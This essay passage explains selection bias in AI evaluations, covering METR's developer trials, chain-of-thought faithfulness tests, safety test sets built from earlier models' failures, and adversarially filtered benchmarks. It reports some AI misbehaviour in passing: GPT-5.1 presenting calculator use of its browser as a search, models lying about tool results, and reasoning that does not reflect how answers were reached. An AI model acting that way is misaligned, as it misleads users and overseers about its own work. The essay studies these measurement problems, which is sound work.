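Selection affected the follow-up at two points before randomisation. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the share who felt this way was growing. One original participant told METR they wanted to help but "really like using AI". Among those who joined, 30% to 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks that the lower pay probably made the selection worse, but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

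In both cases the developer decided before the coin flip, so the flip could not have influenced the decision. This is selection without a collider. The comparison is sound for the tasks developers submitted, but it may be wrong for their work as a whole if AI helps more with the tasks they withheld.

Suppose developers have work that would take 100 hours without AI. They submit 80 hours of it to the trial, on which AI saves 10%, and withhold the other 20 hours, on which AI saves 50%. The trial correctly measures a 10% saving on the submitted tasks, but across all the work AI saves 8 + 10 = 18 hours, or 18%.

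The early trial was open to the same problem. Becker and colleagues noted that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to take part, and found no clear evidence of how this affected the result. They had also asked for tasks of at most two hours, which participants said were smaller than their usual work. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who run trials of how AI affects human performance. Paskov and colleagues class recruitment as a threat to external validity (whether a result holds for other people and settings), which fits this account of the refusals.

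### Tasks dropped after the coin flip

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Here the exposure itself affects which tasks are in the data. If the length of a task also affects whether the developer finishes it, the causal graph contains this path:

AI allowed → task finished ← length of task → time taken

Another arrow runs directly from "AI allowed" to "time taken", representing the effect METR wants to estimate. "Task finished" is a collider, and analysing only finished tasks conditions on it.

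The table below uses an invented trial in which AI has no effect. In each group, 50 tasks take one hour and 50 take three hours.

| Tasks that developers drop | Average with AI | Average without AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 hours | 2.00 hours | None |
| Half the long tasks, only without AI | 2.00 hours | 1.67 hours | 20% slower |
| Half the short tasks, only without AI | 2.00 hours | 2.33 hours | 14% faster |
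| Half of each kind, only without AI | 2.00 hours | 2.00 hours | None |
| Half the long tasks, in both groups | 1.67 hours | 1.67 hours | None |

In this example, dropping tasks causes collider bias only if it leaves the two groups with different mixes of long and short tasks. If length doesn't affect which tasks are dropped, losing many more from one group than the other reduces precision but doesn't bias the comparison. Dropping long tasks equally in both groups doesn't bias it either, though the result then describes a set of shorter tasks.

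The most likely pattern is probably that developers give up on long tasks when they can't use AI, which would make AI look less helpful than it is. But they might also skip short, tedious jobs that they would normally hand to an AI tool, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

Researchers have a better chance of correcting for dropped tasks than for withheld ones, because METR received a description of every submitted task before the coin flip but has no record of tasks that developers never submitted. The developers' forecasts also help, since comparing tasks with similar forecasts partly removes the bias caused by differences in task length. But in the early study, the correlation between forecast and actual times for no-AI tasks was only 0.59, so adjusting for the forecasts would probably leave some of the bias. For the developer who finished no tasks without AI, positivity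 fails, and reweighting that person's data cannot supply the missing comparison.

METR judged this loss less severe than the refusals before randomisation. In the early study, Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had not accidentally left out any tasks, and saw no sign of bias in the tasks that developers had dropped on purpose.

### Why the estimate is probably a lower bound

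METR argues that the follow-up probably understates how much AI speeds up these developers, because it lacks the developers and tasks with the highest expected gains. It adds that the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

This argument depends on developers having some idea of where AI helps most. Participants in the early study expected a large speed-up and got a slowdown, but people can be wrong about the average gain and still know which tasks benefit more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the follow-up data, found some support for this. It estimated that AI made developers 12% faster on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% faster on the rest. However, the author did not calculate the uncertainty of this difference and chose the one-hour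 threshold partly because it made the difference larger.

The same reanalysis estimated a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample, which would rise to 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and had gains near the top of the observed range. The author does not offer 20% as a best guess, and half is probably too high for the tasks. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of surveyed developers who withheld some tasks, and they may have withheld only a few each.

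Timekeeping errors could also have biased the trial's estimate of AI's benefit. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. The trial understated the benefit if they counted the waiting time, and overstated it if they left out time they had spent supervising the agent.

Saving time on tasks is also different from producing more value. In a note on how developers change their work in response to AI, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four code changes. If AI doubles the speed of the code changes, the old workload takes six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. But if the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, they now write four documents and make eight code changes a day. That workload would have taken 12 hours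 without AI, so the gain measured on it is 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two figures.

Many of the tasks developers withheld from the trial may be ones they would attempt only with AI. Including these tasks would raise the measured speed-up, possibly above the gain in the value of what developers produce. METR's lower bound is therefore easier to defend for time saved on developers' current work than for that gain in value.

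The comparison group may also have changed. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who depend on AI are now slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. If so, even a trial in which no one refused to work without AI would overstate how much faster developers are than their predecessors, though it would correctly measure how much they would slow down if they lost AI today.

"Lower bound" here refers only to the likely direction of the bias. Chance could still have made the estimates too favourable to AI, and both intervals allow for a slowdown of up to 9%.

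### What a redesign would fix

METR listed six ways to continue the research. They deal with different parts of the problem.

| Method | What it would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More developers might join and finish their tasks | Some heavy AI users might still refuse, and longer projects might not fit |
| A fixed task for everyone | Developers could not withhold tasks | They could still decline or quit, and the task might not resemble their usual work |
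| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks | More might refuse, and the estimate would be less precise |
| Data on ordinary AI use | Nobody would have to give up AI | People choose when to use AI, so confounding returns |
| Questionnaires | Researchers could reach people who refuse a trial | Respondents are volunteers too, and may misjudge their own speed |
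| Tests of AI agents working alone | The result would not depend on human volunteers | The tests measure what agents can do, not how much they help people |

Randomising developers instead of tasks could worsen the selection bias if people leave after learning their group. Some developers who would accept doing half their tasks without AI would refuse to do all of them that way. They would leave only the group without AI, and if they work at a different speed from the others, this would cause collider bias. METR would also need to collect the task lists before telling developers their group, since people who know they can use AI may choose different tasks.

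In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Google researchers randomly assigned 96 of the company's engineers to complete the same task with or without three AI features. The engineers with AI were about 21% faster. But Becker and colleagues caution that it is hard to draw conclusions about real-world work from artificial tasks.

Surveys are also prone to selection bias. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR also warned that trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because doing the same work without AI will take comparatively more effort.

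*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR assessment of Anthropic that used performance data, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The assessment did not require anyone to work without AI, but it had no randomised comparison to support that attribution.

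Researchers could also drop the no-AI group. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing only people who use AI and estimating how long the task would take a person without it. This avoids the refusals, but the result then depends on how accurate the estimates are.

METR's research notes up to the end of November 2026 include no repeat of the developer trial, but do include a pilot comparing two AI models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since everyone could use AI, the design removes the main reason developers had for refusing. But it measures only the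 benefit of the newer model over the older one, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

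## Reasoning tests that keep only the correct answers

Some tasks were missing from METR's data because developers never finished them. In some tests of AI models, evaluators themselves remove cases based on how the model answered.

These tests concern a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before giving an answer. Safety researchers want to read this reasoning to check how a model reached a decision. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, which means it reflects the process that produced the answer. One test is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a model writes that 12 × 3 = 36 and 36 + 5 = 41. An evaluator changes the result of the first step to 30 and has the model continue from there. If the answer depends on that step, it should now be 35. If it is still 41, the model either corrected the error or got its answer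 some other way.

Some evaluators have good reason to score only the problems that the model originally got right. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) searched models' solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, for illogical jumps that the models did not acknowledge. It discarded wrong answers to focus on reasoning that was unfaithful rather than merely mistaken. But this filter selects cases after the model has acted, based on whether its answer was correct.

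Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how keeping only correct answers can distort a faithfulness score and measured the distortion on four models. By the covariance identity, the filtered score is too high if the model responds properly to edits more often on problems it gets right, and too low if it does so less often.

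### Two routes to a wrong score

Pan and Pan's causal graph has two routes by which the filter can change the score:

reliance on written reasoning → correct answer ← hidden shortcut

correct answer ← difficulty → proper response to the edit

A shortcut here is any way of reaching the answer that bypasses the written reasoning, such as copying a hint in the prompt. Relying on the written reasoning and taking a shortcut can both lead to a correct answer, so correctness is a collider. Relying on the reasoning also makes the model respond properly to an edit to it.

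Suppose a model relies on its reasoning for 50 of 100 problems and has a shortcut for 50, and the two are unrelated. Then it has both for 25 problems, neither for 25, only the reasoning for 25 and only the shortcut for 25. If either is enough for a correct answer, the model gets 75 problems right and relies on its reasoning for 50 of them. Keeping only the correct answers therefore raises the measured rate of reliance on reasoning from 50% to 67%. It also makes reasoning and shortcuts look related, because among the correct answers the model relies on its reasoning every time it lacks a shortcut but only half the time when it has one.

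However, the shortcut is not what inflates the score in this example. Without any shortcuts, the model would get right only the 50 problems where it relied on its reasoning, and the filtered score would be 100%. If p is the share of problems where the model relies on its reasoning and s is the share where it has a shortcut, Pan and Pan's formula for this simple case is

gap = p(1−p)(1−s) / (p + (1−p)s),

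which shrinks as s grows. The score is too high because relying on the reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, and shortcuts dilute this by letting other cases through the filter. The collider explains only the false association between reliance and shortcuts.

Keeping only correct answers can also understate how often a model relies on its written reasoning, if relying on it makes the model less accurate. In Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, one small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, spotted anachronisms with 78% accuracy when it answered directly and 67% when it reasoned first.

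The second route is difficulty, which doesn't require reliance or shortcuts. If a model is less likely to solve hard problems and also less likely to respond properly when someone edits them, keeping only correct answers leaves too many easy problems in the sample. This is the same kind of error as sampling too few agentic tasks. Evaluators could correct it by weighting the problems if they had a good measure of difficulty.

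In theory, the filter could reverse the ranking of two models. Pan and Pan calculate a case in which one model relies on its reasoning for 45% of problems and another for 70%, but the first scores 50% after filtering and the second 31%. The case rests on the extreme assumption that reasoning without a shortcut succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the second model would get only about 2.5% of the problems right. When they raise that success rate to 10%, reversals occur in only 3 of the 39,999 combinations they try.

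### The gap on arithmetic problems

To measure the distortion, evaluators need to score the model's response to an edit even when its original answer was wrong. Pan and Pan therefore used chains of integer arithmetic in which later steps depend on earlier results. A program recalculated the correct answer after each edit, so they could compute the score with and without the filter.

The researchers replaced a line of the problem with a new value and gave the model the edited problem as a separate task, rather than editing the model's own reasoning. A "proper response" therefore means solving the edited problem correctly. The experiment measures the filter's effect cleanly but gives only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because a model that can solve a problem can probably solve a close variant, whether or not its written reasoning determines its answers.

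The four models came from the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek.

| Model | Problems | Original answer correct | Proper response, all problems | Proper response, correct answers only | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
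| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

GLM-5.3 responded properly on 299 of the 515 problems it had solved and on 208 of the 485 it had not. Across the four models, the odds of a proper response were 1.70 times as high when the original answer was correct (p < 0.000001). GLM-5.3 contributes most of this evidence, but the association remained without its data (p = 0.025). The intervals for the two smaller runs include zero.

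Two other models solved all 20 original problems, so the filter removed nothing and the gap was zero. One of them, Qwen3.8-max, solved only 12 of the edited versions. The edited problems must have posed some additional difficulty, so the proper-response score is not just a second measure of accuracy on the originals.

### How much difficulty explains

Pan and Pan measured each problem's difficulty by the number of operations that could be edited in it. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of problems with one such operation and 36% of those with eight, while its rate of proper responses fell from 92% to 41%. Differences between difficulty levels accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap (95% interval 27% to 69%). The figure for DeepSeek-v4-flash was 21.9%, but its interval was so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative.

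These percentages don't show how much of the gap was caused by difficulty. A different measure, based on how far the edit moved the correct answer, accounted for only 26.6% of the gap in the same GLM-5.3 data. The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since GLM-5.3 responded properly to 55% of problems with eleven operations but only 38% of those with three.

Pan and Pan also tried inverse-probability weighting, using the number of operations to estimate the chance that GLM-5.3 would solve each problem. This removed 23% or 34% of the gap, depending on how they estimated that chance. Weighting worked much better in UK Biobank. Exchangeability fails here because solved and unsolved problems tend to differ even when they have the same number of operations. Among problems with eight operations, for example, GLM-5.3 responded properly on 50% of those it had solved and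 41% overall.

Most of the gap is therefore still unexplained. Some of it probably comes from difficulty that the operation count doesn't measure. The original and edited problems share most of their arithmetic, so whatever makes one hard is likely to make the other hard too. But the data cannot separate this from other explanations.

### Whether the models used shortcuts

The problems also contained a possible shortcut, a stated value that matched the correct answer about 70% of the time. Pan and Pan left this value unchanged when they edited a problem, so a model that copied it could get the original right but would fail the edited version. Their detector found no copying in the main runs, so those runs could not test the collider route.

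The detector would have missed any correct value that a model copied without mentioning it, because it flagged an answer only if the answer matched the stated value and either the answer was wrong or the reasoning mentioned that value. The sizes of the gaps don't support the simple shortcut formula either. The formula predicts gaps 6 to 12 times as large as those observed, and fitting it to DeepSeek-v4-flash's results requires a negative share of problems with shortcuts.

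In separate small tests, Pan and Pan gave models a value, described it as definitive, and told them to rely on it. When the value was wrong, DeepSeek-v4-pro followed it on all 12 problems and Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 6, while GLM-5.2 ignored it on all 5. In one case, a model worked out the correct answer in its reasoning and then gave the stated value instead. A faithfulness test should catch this behaviour, but a filter on correctness would discard the case because the final answer was wrong. The same behaviour would have passed the filter if the stated value had been correct.

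Outside arithmetic, models may more often reach their answers by routes that their written reasoning doesn't show. Cox and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five models' internal activations and could usually predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. The predictions were least accurate for logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But they ran this test only on answers that were originally correct, so the same selection problem could affect its results.

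### Which published tests use the filter

Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers on faithfulness and related tests and recorded which cases each analysis scored. They identify two that keep only correct answers. One is the Putnam study, and the other is in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which examines how much individual sentences of reasoning matter. For a different set of mathematics problems, Bogdan and colleagues deliberately used one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem.

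Other papers in the review select on the model's behaviour in different ways. One keeps cases where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and another keeps cases where the model switches to the hinted answer when a hint is added. Several select for correct answers only when choosing training data or examples, which doesn't directly affect what the final score describes. Pan and Pan did not sample the papers systematically, so the review cannot show how common the filter is in the field.

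Keeping only correct answers is appropriate for measuring how often correct answers rest on bad reasoning. It makes models harder to compare, because each model's rate describes only the problems it solved. In the Putnam study, models solved between 41 (Qwen 72B) and 172 (DeepSeek R1) of the 215 problems. Arcuschin and colleagues found fewer unfaithful shortcuts in models trained to reason at length, but those models also solved more problems, so the comparison involves different sets of problems as well as different models.

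In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) edited the models' own written steps in problems that required looking up a chain of two to six made-up facts. The edit changed the answer as predicted 88% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 68% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. But they used only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller one. In a stricter test that altered the model's internal activations, the smaller model's score fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. If it also failed more of the long problems, the filter probably raised its overall score and made the difference between the models look too small.

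It is unclear whether a similar gap exists for other kinds of reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks models' reasoning against a supplied text, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer, for example because the model had memorised the relevant fact. Keeping only correct answers would therefore remove about half of the flawed solutions, but whether this raised or lowered the score would depend on how many sound solutions it also removed. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) found only weak or inconsistent associations between faithfulness and correctness on mathematics and multi-step questions, so the filter may cause little error there.

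### Scoring the wrong answers too

Pan and Pan advise evaluators to score every item whenever they can determine how the model should respond to the edit, and otherwise to state which items the score describes. Han, Lee and Do (2026) follow the second part of this advice in *RFEval*. Their test inserts reasoning that argues for a wrong answer, so they exclude cases where the model already held that position. For every model and task, they report the share of cases that remain, which averages 87% for mathematics but only 47% for judging whether a scientific paper should be accepted.

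Scoring every problem removes the selection, but the results are still hard to interpret. In Pan and Pan's runs, models responded properly to the edit on 38% to 51% of the problems they had originally got wrong. They may have been following the steps and made an unrelated slip the first time, or it may be coincidence. Pan and Pan also counted missing and unreadable answers as failures; leaving them out would have reduced the four gaps by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

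All the evidence for the gap comes from arithmetic. GLM-5.3 solved 99.5% of a set of logic-circuit problems, which left almost no wrong answers to filter out. A trial using problems about paths through a network failed because only 3 of 20 responses to the edited versions were readable. Problems in ordinary language often have no single correct answer after an edit, so evaluators may be unable to score the wrong answers.

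Evaluators who keep only the correct answers can still calculate how far off the filtered score could be. GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of the problems and responded properly on 58.1% of those, which is 29.9% of all problems. If the wrong answers had been impossible to score, its overall rate could have been anywhere from 29.9%, if it responded properly on none of the remaining problems, to 78.4%, if it responded properly on all of them. The width of this range equals the share of answers that were wrong, so for a model with 95% accuracy it would be 5 percentage points.

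## Safety prompts chosen because an earlier model failed on them

Keeping only a model's correct answers selects cases by what the tested model did. Developers also build safety tests from prompts on which an earlier model misbehaved, then run a new model on them. The earlier model's behaviour affects which prompts are in the test, but the new model's behaviour cannot, because the developer chooses the prompts before the new model has replied to anything. Developers often use these tests to compare the two models.

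### How prompts enter a safety test

People write some test prompts by hand. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report published with the model, includes results on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In other tests, a model writes the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on prompts that attacker models wrote to get dangerous help from earlier GPT models.

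Developers can also take prompts from real conversations. For one test of o1, OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In each category of harm, it picked the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest on an automated moderation tool. This method selects alarming requests, whether or not any model answered them badly.

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI chose them because a model had misbehaved. It adopted them in 2025 because its recent models were nearly perfect on the older standard test, which OpenAI said could no longer register small improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says the prompts were built around cases where "our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses" and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior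 before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company reports the results in system cards and uses them to help decide whether to launch a model.

### Two equally safe models

Such a test can mislead. In an invented example, three types of prompt each make up 1% of traffic, and neither model ever fails on the other 97%.

| Type of prompt | Share of traffic | Old model fails | New model fails | Old model's failures in 100,000 conversations |
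|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both models | 1% | 50% | 50% | 500 |
| Hard only for the old model | 1% | 50% | 0% | 500 |
| Hard only for the new model | 1% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Everything else | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All traffic | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1,000 |

The developer collects the 1,000 prompts on which the old model failed and runs both models on them. The old model fails again on 500 (50%). The new model fails on half of the 500 prompts that are hard for both models and on none of the others, for a total of 250 (25%). The new model looks twice as safe as the old one, although users would see the same number of failures from each.

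The rerun gives the right result for those 1,000 prompts but the wrong one for traffic, entirely because the mix of prompts differs. Whether a prompt enters the test depends on its type and on how the old model's first reply happened to turn out. The replies in the rerun are new, so among prompts of the same type, being in the test is unrelated to whether a model fails this time. This is therefore selection without a collider, with prompt type as the effect modifier. Positivity also fails, because the test contains no prompts that are hard only for the new model.

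Comparing the new model's 25% failure rate with the old model's original replies would be a different mistake. Those replies are all failures, because the developer selected the prompts for that reason. Even a new model identical to the old one would seem to have halved its failures, from 100% to 50%, an effect that statisticians call regression to the mean. Running the old model again avoids this, but only if its replies vary. A model that always answered a given prompt in the same way would repeat all 1,000 failures.

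The developer can't fix the comparison by dividing both scores by a constant either. The old model fails 50 times as often in the rerun as in traffic, and the new model 25 times as often. Dividing both scores by 50 gives 1% and 0.5%, so the new model still looks twice as safe, even though both fail on 1% of traffic. OpenAI makes this kind of correction in a test of whether replies differ in stereotyped ways between users with typically male and typically female names. It chose more than 600 prompts that produced a lot of bias in an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini, and divides the score by 10 because it considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. That may give a reasonable rough estimate for one model, but it assumes that the factor is the same for every model.

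If the developer could add the 1,000 prompts that the new model would fail on in 100,000 conversations, each model would fail on 37.5% of the combined set and the comparison would be fair. The developer cannot do this before release because no record of those failures exists yet.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

A developer can avoid the problem by sampling conversations without regard to how the old model replied. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested such a method, called deployment simulation, at OpenAI. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then labelled each reply for various kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast.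 After release, the researchers had it label real replies from the new model in the same way and compared the two rates.

In the invented example, this method would sample all three types of prompt in their true proportions and give both models a failure rate of 1%. It relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one, and on that model behaving in the replay as it would in the live product.

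The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including harassment, sexual content and lying about tool results. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the conversations were not a sample of all use.

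The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before releasing the model, then improved the method and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team had looked at the production results when they registered the final forecasts; they first did so the next day.

The method can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of the replayed conversations would have caught this "calculator hacking" before release.

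### Which test predicted the changes

The study had results from both methods for nine categories of disallowed content across three upgrades (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4). That gives 27 cases in which each method could predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

| Cases | Number | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
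| All comparable cases | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| Production rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Production rate changed less | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Changed at least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 only | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the large changes, where three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremism. Every model scored 0.0% on the extremist prompts, so the test predicted no change in any of the three upgrades, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as wrong. That is fair when judging the test's usefulness, since a test that no model fails can't predict changes, but it isn't evidence that selecting on past failures led the developer to expect a change in the wrong direction. Extremism was also very rare in production, where GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 replies amounts to about four replies in a sample of 200,000.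 Without this category, the two methods differ by two cases out of ten.

Both methods got seven of nine directions right for GPT-5.4, the only model with blind forecasts.

The Challenging Prompts are a much worse guide to how often failures happen in production. The ratio of the test failure rate to the production rate varies enormously between categories, as these figures for GPT-5.4 show.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures in production, per 100,000 replies | Approximate ratio |
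|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |

In production, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as graphic violence, even though it scored worse on the test for graphic violence. The test scores therefore can't be read as relative frequencies in production.

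To compare the Challenging Prompts fairly with the simulation, Williams and colleagues converted the prompts' test scores into predicted production rates. For each category, they fitted a line on a logarithmic scale relating earlier models' test scores to their production rates. Only three earlier models were available, so each line rests on three points. The simulation's forecast was better than the one from the Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories.

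Non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with crimes that don't involve physical violence, produced one of the largest differences. Failures on the Challenging Prompts fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to 0.0% for GPT-5.4, and the fitted line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0 and only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2. This would be expected if OpenAI had fixed the failures in the test but not others, though the study didn't check that explanation.

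### What weakens the result

Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation did slightly worse than simply forecasting that each rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level. The study's main measure, used for this comparison, scores forecasts by how probable they made the observed counts. The difference was well within chance (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the simulation was better).

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate moved at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a no-change forecast must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those 11 categories. The figure of 12 out of 13 has a related limitation, because the researchers selected those cases by their outcomes. It makes sense to care less about small changes, whose direction may be noise. But a developer deciding whether to release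 a model doesn't yet know which categories will change a lot, so 20 out of 27 is closer to the accuracy it could expect.

Individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, close to the simulation's forecast of 198. Calculator hacking rose from 11 to 35, but the forecast was 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute this 21-fold error mainly to differences between the replay and the live product. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the whole series.

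The researchers also corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One was in the code that converted Challenging Prompts scores into rates. Fixing it made that method look better, so the evidence that the simulation beat it weakened from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and the paper no longer treats this result as confirmatory. The other was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Correcting it removed the simulation's small average lead over the no-change forecast. Both corrections went against the researchers' own method, which is some reassurance about their honesty, but they also show how easily results based on so few categories can shift.

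OpenAI owns all the models and the private conversations and employs the researchers, so outsiders cannot repeat the main analysis. The same model labelled the simulated and the real replies. If it consistently missed some kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and the measured rate would agree, but both would be too low.

The study doesn't isolate why the Challenging Prompts predicted poorly. They differ from the simulation's prompts in how OpenAI selected them, but probably also in their age and number. Their mistakes also don't fit the invented example very well, because the test in that example makes the newer model look better than it should. Leaving out ties, the Challenging Prompts gave the wrong direction eight times, and in five of those they made the newer model look worse. The example may not apply, since OpenAI describes the models whose failures supplied the prompts only as "existing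 models". If those models were all older than GPT-5, none of the models in the study would have had the old model's disadvantage.

The scores also tended to move together across categories. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in all eight categories with any failures, and GPT-5.2 then did better than GPT-5.1 in all eight, whereas production rates rose in some categories and fell in others. The test may have measured each model's general strictness and missed the differences between kinds of harm.

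In a direct experiment, researchers could draw two samples of equal size from the same recent traffic, one at random and one only from conversations where the old model failed. They could then run the old and new models on both samples, label the replies in the same way, and see which sample better predicted the change in production.

### Test sets built to defeat a particular model

Research on tests of ability gives cleaner evidence, because it tests the same models on a question set before and after selection. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of language questions by removing those that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model. They did this with 18 adversaries. Stronger adversaries generally left questions that were harder for every model. On one set, most models scored 80–90%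 before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest adversaries.

But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, partly because the scores were now so close together that a few questions could change a model's place. When the tested model and the adversary started from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places, and it never rose. The filter also tended to keep questions whose answers human annotators disagreed on, so some of the added difficulty may have come from ambiguous or wrong labels. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary itself to measure how hard such a test is.

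Many newer tests filter questions with a panel of models instead of one. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score when the same answers are used to filter the questions and to score the model. The vote matters only when the rest of the panel is evenly split, and then a wrong answer keeps the question and a right answer removes it. In simulated panels for BigCodeBench, a programming test, being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points with a panel of 8 and 0.39 points with a panel of 96.

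Li then scored the models on the same tasks in another prompt format, whose answers the filter had not used. With a panel of eight, the penalty was 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 for the answers used in the filter. Most of the penalty therefore came from selecting on the answers themselves, as when the old model's original failures are counted. The rest came from keeping tasks that the model tends to find hard, as with the 50% in the rerun. This split is approximate because the new format may also change which tasks are hard.

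The filter can also lower the scores of related models that were not on the panel. When four of the eight panel members came from one line of models, other models in that line scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel. Successive models from one developer probably have similar weaknesses too. If so, prompts taken from an old model's failures would favour its successor less than the invented example suggests, but they would make all of that developer's models look worse compared with a competitor's.

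These penalties don't always change the order of the models. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, excludes questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Li compared five of those models and 70 unrelated ones on the remaining questions and on the original full set, and could not establish that any pair had truly swapped places. After adding models derived from the panel models, he found 36 clear swaps. In each, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2, the family that supplied four of the eight panel models.

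*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used a milder filter. It dropped the questions that six models all answered correctly, tested a seventh model on the rest, and repeated this until each of the seven models had been left out once. Selection lowered scores by 8–16%, but the left-out models ranked in the same order as on the full set. A model from outside the group scored 72% on all the questions and 59% on the selected ones. On this test, the filtered scores were a poor estimate of general performance but could still be used to compare models.

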